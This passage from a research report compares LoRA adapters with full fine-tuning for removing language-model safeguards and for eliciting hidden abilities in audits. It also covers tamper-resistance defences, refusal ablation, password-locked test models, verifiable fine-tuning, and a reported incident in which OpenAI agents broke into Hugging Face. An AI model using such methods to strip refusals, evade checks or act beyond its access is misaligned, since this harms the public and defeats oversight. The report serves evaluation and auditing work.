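A perfect defence against full fine-tuning would also stop LoRA, because full fine-tuning can make any weight change that a LoRA adapter can. A defence against LoRA would not necessarily stop full fine-tuning. Lermen and colleagues suggested that future methods might guarantee resistance to LoRA up to a certain rank, but someone with the weights could get around such a defence by using a higher rank or training every weight.

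Actual defences are far from perfect in this sense. TAR makes the weights that restore the model's dangerous knowledge harder to reach through the kinds of training it simulated, but it does not eliminate them. LoRA follows a different path through weight space than full fine-tuning does, even on the same data, so a defence that simulated only one of the two may not stop the other.

Tamirisa and colleagues trained TAR only against simulated full fine-tuning attacks, in which every weight could change. Only two of the 26 attacks in the biology test used adapters. The researchers acknowledge that TAR showed "varying robustness" to parameter-efficient fine-tuning, and the average score of 35.2% across all 26 attacks could easily hide a failure against adapters. If both adapter attacks had restored the undefended score of 70.5%, the other 24 would only have needed to average 32.3% to produce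 the same overall average. For a second version of TAR, meant to preserve refusals, neither the simulated attacks nor the tests included adapters.

Adding adapters to the simulated attacks might help. TAR at first failed against a two-stage full fine-tuning attack, which raised the biology score to 58.7%. After Tamirisa and colleagues included a shorter version of that attack in the training, the same attack reached only 29.7%. But this also shows how closely the defence depends on its training. Adapters vary in rank, in the layers they cover and in how they are initialised, and a defence trained against a few of them might not hold against the rest.

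A defence may not even carry over from a weak LoRA attack to a strong one. Hossain and colleagues tuned the settings of two defences, Booster and a variant of TAR, against a deliberately weakened form of LoRA fine-tuning. Booster lowered the harmfulness of Qwen3-8B after the weak attack from 0.56 to 0.07, but under full-strength LoRA, every model with either defence reached at least 0.82. They cite a review which found that developers of defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, but that the best defences hold for only several hundred when other people test them.

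There is no good evidence yet that any defence reliably stops adapters but not full fine-tuning, or the reverse. Published tests mostly either examine one method thoroughly and the other much less, or find that both remove the safeguards. A fair test would search for the best settings for each method, limit how much ability the model can lose, and report the two results separately.

### Complying and knowing

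A tampered model is dangerous only if it complies with harmful requests and has enough knowledge to help. Compliance and knowledge can change separately. Lermen and colleagues' adapter made Llama 2-Chat comply without adding to its knowledge, while fine-tuning that reverses unlearning restores knowledge. Full fine-tuning of Qwen3-8B without a limit raised compliance but destroyed knowledge.

Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, combine the two in one number:

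effective dangerous capability = compliance rate × accuracy

The compliance rate comes from open-ended dangerous requests, while accuracy comes from WMDP, whose questions are harmless enough that models seldom refuse them. The toolkit takes the most probable of the four answer letters as the model's answer, even if the model would have started its reply with a refusal, so that a refusal does not count as a lack of knowledge.

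Suppose a model answers 70% of the WMDP questions correctly and complies with 5% of dangerous requests. Its effective dangerous capability is 0.7 × 0.05, or 3.5%. If tampering raises compliance to 90% and doesn't change accuracy, this rises to 63%. Dombrowski and colleagues call the 59.5-point difference the safety gap. If the tampering also cut accuracy to 40%, effective dangerous capability would be only 36%, so the formula penalises damage to the model without a separate limit on that damage.

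The formula gives a rough estimate. A model that knows nothing gets about 25% of WMDP questions right by guessing, so it would score about 25% if it complied with every request. Multiplying the two rates also assumes that a model is equally likely to comply whether or not it knows the answer. Multiple-choice questions can't show whether a model could guide someone through a long practical task. Dombrowski and colleagues would prefer realistic requests with answers checked by experts, but they know of no such test and point out that publishing one could be dangerous.

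The distinction helps explain why LoRA removes refusals as well as full fine-tuning does. Making a model comply takes only a small change. The toolkit includes refusal ablation, which involves no training and removes a single direction from what each weight matrix can write into the model's activations. That is a rank-1 change to each matrix, so even the smallest LoRA adapter could in principle reproduce it. Dombrowski and colleagues found that refusal ablation preserved the quality of the model's ordinary answers better than fine-tuning did.

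Hossain and colleagues tested safeguards based on refusal but not those based on ignorance, such as filtered pretraining data. LoRA and full fine-tuning nearly tied in their tests, which is good evidence about getting a model to comply but little evidence about teaching it something dangerous that it doesn't know. Che and colleagues come closer to testing the latter because they measured knowledge, but all their models had learned the biology before the unlearning began.

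Small models show most clearly that a model can comply with harmful requests without giving very dangerous help. After tampering, the smallest Qwen model that Hossain and colleagues tested, with 0.6 billion weights, refused 12% of requests, while the version with 8 billion refused 10%. The smaller model's harmfulness score was lower, at 0.76 compared with 0.84, mainly because its answers were vaguer and less convincing. Dombrowski and colleagues similarly found that the safety gap widened with model size across Llama and Qwen models with between 0.5 and 405 billion weights. An adapter that teaches a model nothing new and only stops it from refusing can therefore elicit more dangerous help from a larger model than from a smaller one.

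## What an auditor limited to adapters can conclude

Most of the researchers in the earlier sections had the weights of the models they tested and could train them however they liked. An outside auditor of a closed model, which the developer keeps on its own servers, depends on the developer for access and may be offered adapter training or no training at all. What the auditor can conclude then depends on how likely the permitted training was to reveal a dangerous ability, and on whether the developer actually ran that training.

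### Training a model without holding its weights

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) discusses how developers could let auditors fine-tune a model without leaking its weights. The simplest way is a fine-tuning service, where the auditor uploads examples and settings, the developer's servers do the training, and the auditor queries the result. A broader version, which the paper calls "de facto white-box" access, lets the auditor run any procedure on the model but not copy it. In another proposal, the auditor writes and debugs tests with full access to a mock model, then sends them to the developer to run on the real one.

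Auditors can also work on the developer's premises, where they might use the developer's own training code. This could save a lot of time. Casper and colleagues say that finding good code and settings for fine-tuning often takes weeks or months.

A third option is an enclave, a protected part of a processor that hides its contents even from the machine's operator and lets outsiders verify which program it is running. Charnock and colleagues note that enclaves still require all parties to be online at the same time, and that such tools probably need to handle large computations more efficiently before developers can rely on them.

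Adapters suit a shared service especially well. At two bytes per weight, an 8-billion-weight Llama model takes up about 16 gigabytes, and a rank-32 adapter on all its layers takes up about 175 megabytes. A service with 100 customers would need 1.6 terabytes to store one fully fine-tuned copy per customer, but only about 34 gigabytes to store one base model and 100 adapters. Adapters also take less memory to train. A developer can share an adapter file without sharing the model, but a fully fine-tuned copy is a complete working model.

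Adapters help less with enclaves, because even a frozen base model has to be in memory during training, and the enclaves in one recent experiment had only 16 gigabytes. The developer already has the hardware for full fine-tuning on its premises, so the main reasons to use adapters there are cost and staff time.

An auditor might have to work with a service like Tinker, a commercial product from Thinking Machines Lab that offers LoRA but not full fine-tuning. Its default rank is 32, and a helper function currently multiplies a full fine-tuning learning rate by ten to get one for LoRA. That factor was too low for some models in the experiments described earlier, so an auditor who accepted the defaults could train too slowly and miss an ability. An auditor could also download Tinker's open models, such as Qwen, and train them in full elsewhere. With a closed model, the developer's service may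 be the only choice.

### Access on paper and in practice

Two classifications of auditor access cover fine-tuning, but neither separates adapters from full fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues class fine-tuning with white-box access, which lets an auditor work with a model's weights and internal activations. Charnock and colleagues put fine-tuning on the auditor's own data at the middle, "grey-box" level, as long as the developer doesn't filter the data. A filter that rejects harmful-looking examples could block the demonstrations an auditor needs most. They put fine-tuning with a custom loss function, which lets the auditor decide what the training rewards, at their deepest level. An auditor without demonstrations may therefore need deeper access than one who has them, unless the service already offers reinforcement learning.

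The main official standard is the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), a chapter in a set of guidelines for complying with the EU's AI Act. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the Code as voluntary, and the Commission says this chapter concerns only the few companies with the most advanced models. Companies that sign it agree to test their models with state-of-the-art elicitation, for which the Code gives fine-tuning as an example, and to test whether their safeguards withstand attacks such as fine-tuning.

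The Code requires this elicitation to at least match what the relevant misusers could do. It doesn't mention adapters, but it implies that testing with them is enough if outsiders can reach the model only through a LoRA service. If the developer publishes the weights, or thieves could plausibly steal them, tests with adapters alone fall short unless there is evidence that full fine-tuning would elicit little more.

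The Code also requires most companies that sign it to bring in independent evaluators and says they should get adequate access, which can include activations, gradients and the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. For most tests, at least 20 business days is appropriate. The list of access doesn't name fine-tuning. Charnock and colleagues read the Code's minimum as querying the model, including versions without safeguards, and treat fine-tuning as more than that minimum. They also cite a recommendation from the AI Evaluator Forum that evaluators should be able to fine-tune a model whenever its users can.

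In 2025, outside evaluators often got much less. According to Charnock and colleagues, those testing Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. OpenAI had offered fine-tuning on custom data as early as 2023, but Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluators who had tried white-box access on a closed model. Government institutes in Britain and the United States did get several versions of some safeguards and details of how they worked.

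Access was still narrow in some cases in 2026. Goyal and colleagues report that when METR investigated the OpenAI agents that had broken into Hugging Face, it could pursue only seven questions agreed in advance, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from its report. This was an incident investigation, so it is only indirect evidence about access for capability tests. Some developers have started to place evaluators inside the company, and in September 2026 Anthropic announced a partnership with Accenture for this purpose. Embedded evaluators can get deeper access but may be less independent.

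### What each result shows

If an auditor trains an adapter and the model then does something dangerous that it didn't do before, that is strong evidence of a real risk, because anyone with the weights could train the same adapter. Full fine-tuning could also produce the same behaviour, since every LoRA adapter is a possible full update. The adapter may have taught the model part of the ability instead of uncovering it, but someone misusing the model could do the same with similar data. The auditor mainly needs to rule out a false alarm, for example by testing the model on new problems in case it has memorised the answers.

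If the adapter doesn't bring out an ability, how strongly this suggests that the model lacks it depends on how likely the method was to bring it out if it were there. Suppose 20 out of 100 models have a certain hidden ability, and the auditor's method never gives a false alarm.

If 20 of 100 models have the ability and the method finds it in 90% of those 20, it misses two. The auditor gets a negative result for those two and for the 80 models without the ability, so a negative result lowers the chance that a model has the ability from 20% to 2.4% (2 of 82). If the method finds the ability in only half of the 20, it misses ten, and a negative result lowers the chance only to 11% (10 of 90).

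In general, if p is the probability that the model has the ability before the test and d is the detection rate, then

P(ability | negative result) = p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + 1 − p)

The same arithmetic can show how much it matters that the auditor is limited to adapters. Suppose full fine-tuning would find the ability in 90% of the models that have it, and an adapter would find it in 90% of those. The adapter's detection rate is then 81%, and the chance that a negative result is wrong rises from 2.4% to 4.5%. A lack of good demonstrations could easily matter more. If it lowered the detection rate to 50%, the chance would be 11%, whether the auditor trained an adapter or the full model. These rates are also made up, and nobody has measured them for a frontier model.

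Repeating the test helps only if the runs fail for different reasons. Two independent runs that each find the ability half the time will together find it three quarters of the time, which brings the 11% down to 5.9%. But if both runs use the same poor demonstrations, the second may fail whenever the first does. An auditor with time for two runs may learn more by changing the data or switching from demonstrations to rewards than by changing only the random seed.

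Most abilities are also a matter of degree, so the auditor should consider how far the adapter's score is from the level that would cause concern. In the carefully tuned comparisons described earlier, adapters usually came within ten points of full fine-tuning. If a score of 60% would be alarming, a gap of that size could change the conclusion when the best adapter reaches 55%, but would not when it reaches 20%.

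### Making a negative result count

An auditor can ask for several things that raise the detection rate:

- adapters on all the layers, including the MLP layers
- a learning-rate sweep for this model, reaching well above and below the service's default
- several ranks, with any run that collapses treated as a failed run and not as evidence that the ability is missing
- repeated runs with different seeds, with the best model chosen on one set of problems and scored on another
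- unfiltered training data and the version of the model with the fewest safeguards

The auditor still has to estimate the detection rate, which requires models known to have a hidden ability. The developer could make copies of the model under test, plant a password lock in some of them, and give them all to the auditor without saying which are locked. The auditor would run the same procedure on the copies as on the real model. The unlocked copies would show how much scores rise when nothing is hidden, which matters because honest models also improved in the UK AI Security Institute's auditing game.

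A single success on a locked copy proves little. If the auditor finds all n planted abilities, the lowest detection rate that is consistent with this result at 95% confidence is

d = 0.05^(1/n)

This is only 5% for one planted ability, 74% for ten, and 90% for 29. Adapters take less compute to train, so an auditor who uses them can run many more of these trials than one who trains every weight each time.

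A lock made with a low-rank adapter could be too easy for another adapter to undo, so a fairer control would make the lock with full fine-tuning or with an adapter of much higher rank than the auditor's. The planted ability should also resemble the one the auditor is worried about, since locks on multiple-choice answers and on code took very different numbers of demonstrations to undo. Even then, the estimate covers only planted abilities, and the detection rate for natural ones could be lower.

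The auditor can also ask the developer for one full fine-tuning run on the same data, with its own learning-rate sweep, and test the resulting model. This directly measures the gap between the adapter and full fine-tuning for that model and task. One run can reveal a large gap but not a small one, because runs with only a few demonstrations can differ by ten points or more by chance. If the full run does much worse than the adapter, the developer probably trained it badly, and the auditor should ask for another. If the data is too sensitive to share, the auditor and developer could compare the two methods on a harmless task of similar difficulty.

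### Checking that the training really happened

All of this assumes that the developer runs the training the auditor ordered. A developer who wanted a reassuring result could skip most of the training steps, lower the learning rate or return the original model unchanged, any of which would look like a negative result.

*Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents AFTune, a system that lets a customer check a fine-tuning run without seeing the weights. It relies on hashes, short fingerprints that change completely if anyone alters the data. The developer publishes a hash of the base model before any contract exists. AFTune then divides the training run into a grid of blocks, each covering, for example, four layers over eight training steps. At the edges of each block, the developer saves the activations, gradients, weights and optimizer averages, and sends their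 hashes to the customer.

After training, the customer picks some blocks at random. An enclave on the developer's side loads each one, checks the saved data against the hashes, repeats the calculation and compares the results, allowing for small rounding differences. The enclave handles one block at a time, so it never needs to hold the whole model. The output of one block is the input of the next, so the checks form a chain that begins with the published base model and the customer's own data.

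The developer has to commit to the hashes before learning which blocks the customer will pick. Suppose the developer has cheated in 100 of 1,000 blocks and the customer checks ten. The chance that all ten are honest is about 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, so the customer catches the cheating 65% of the time. Jin and colleagues calculated the chances for a model with 8 billion weights trained on 2,048 examples:

| What the developer did | Share of blocks checked | Chance of detection |
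|---|---|---|
| Skipped half the training steps | 5% | 99.3% |
| Skipped a quarter of the steps | 5% | 87.3% |
| Replaced a tenth of the examples | 20% | 35.9% |
| Changed a tenth of the weights at one step | 50% | 50.0% |

Skipped steps are probably an auditor's main worry, and they are also the easiest to detect. With these settings the run has 128 blocks, so checking 5% of them means checking about seven, and each takes the enclave 48 seconds. Replaced examples are harder to catch with random checks, but they enter the model at its first layers, so the auditor can concentrate on the blocks there.

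AFTune made full fine-tuning of this model 21% slower and required 146 gigabytes of saved data. It made training a rank-64 adapter 16% slower and required 115 gigabytes. The adapter reduced storage by only about a fifth because most of the saved data consists of activations and gradients, which both methods produce. Adapters make a bigger difference to zero-knowledge proofs, which can show that a calculation was correct without revealing the weights. These proofs take so much computation that VeriLoRA, a system that uses them to check training, handles only LoRA.

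The auditor also has to check that the trained model is the one answering the test questions, since a developer could train honestly and then serve a different model. AFTune can check answers in the same way, but Jin and colleagues recommend using at least 32-bit numbers, because rounding errors in the 16-bit format common in AI were large enough to hide deliberate changes. They tested language models with up to 14 billion weights, far smaller than the most advanced ones. The method also assumes that nobody has broken into the enclave. It can confirm only that the developer followed the auditor's instructions, so a badly designed adapter run will pass every check and still miss the ability.

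*ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026), a later system, first checks the training steps where the loss or the size of the weight change was unusual. In tests with LoRA, this cut audit time by 49% and 67% in two cases where the provider had altered the learning rate. Skipped steps usually didn't look unusual, and in one case where the ranking missed them all, the audit took 38% longer than random checking. ReplayAudit also requires access to the model, its saved checkpoints and the training data. That might be possible on the developer's premises, but most developers of closed models would probably refuse it elsewhere.

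### Trading access for data and computing power

An auditor who can't get deeper access may be able to get more data or computing power instead. Goyal and colleagues measured how far access, data and computing power can replace one another. They trained small neural networks, called probes, on three auditing tasks, and varied each probe's size, the number of queries it got and how much of the audited model it could see.

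More queries and larger probes helped much more than deeper access for estimating whether a classifier treated two groups differently. But deeper access was essential for detecting whether a developer had swapped the model's answer for its answer to another input. Probes that saw only the final yes-or-no prediction did no better than chance at this, however much data they had.

The third task was to tell whether a language model was lying. Goyal and colleagues scored the probes by how often they rated a random lie as more suspicious than a random honest reply, so guessing gives 0.5. Without access to the model's hidden layers, 3,000 transcripts gave a score of 0.90. With access to one hidden layer, 100 transcripts gave 0.92 and 3,000 gave 0.98. Further layers added little. However, the probes with the most data and access fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on average when tested on kinds of lie they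 had not been trained on. An auditor who practises on planted abilities could similarly do worse on abilities unlike them.

The deepest access Goyal and colleagues tested was to the hidden layers, and they leave access to the weights for future work. Their results therefore can't show how many extra demonstrations would make up for being limited to adapters. Researchers could use the same method to find out by training locked models with adapters and with full fine-tuning on different amounts of data.

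One earlier result suggests that an auditor might gain more from a dozen extra good demonstrations than from permission to train every weight. When Niyigaba and colleagues gave full fine-tuning of Qwen3-32B 16 demonstrations instead of four, its score rose by more than its original lead over LoRA. This inference assumes that LoRA would gain as much from the extra data, which they did not test.

### Tests that developers run themselves

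Developers face none of these restrictions. They can train every weight, use their own reinforcement-learning systems and take as long as they like. OpenAI ran a test of this kind in 2025, while deciding whether to release the weights of its gpt-oss models. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace and colleagues tried to make gpt-oss as capable as possible in biology and hacking, to find out what a hostile user could achieve. The trained models did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" risk level in both fields. They were at most slightly more capable in biology than other open models.

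OpenAI's negative result is more convincing than one from a few adapter runs, because OpenAI had more expertise and computing power than most misusers. But it counts only to the extent that OpenAI's training would have elicited the capabilities a misuser could elicit. Better training data or methods could raise the scores later, and a developer can't take back weights it has published. OpenAI also had a commercial interest in the outcome. Since the weights are now public, outsiders can repeat the test with full fine-tuning, which they can't do for a closed model.

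For closed models, an auditor can use an adapter to check the developer's own test. The developer's best score should be at least as high as the auditor's, since the developer could have trained the same adapter. If the auditor scores higher, the developer's test missed some capability. If the developer scores higher, the difference roughly indicates how much the adapter runs may have missed. The auditor needs the developer's scores and a description of the training to make this comparison. According to Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI once gave METR only an assurance that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results.
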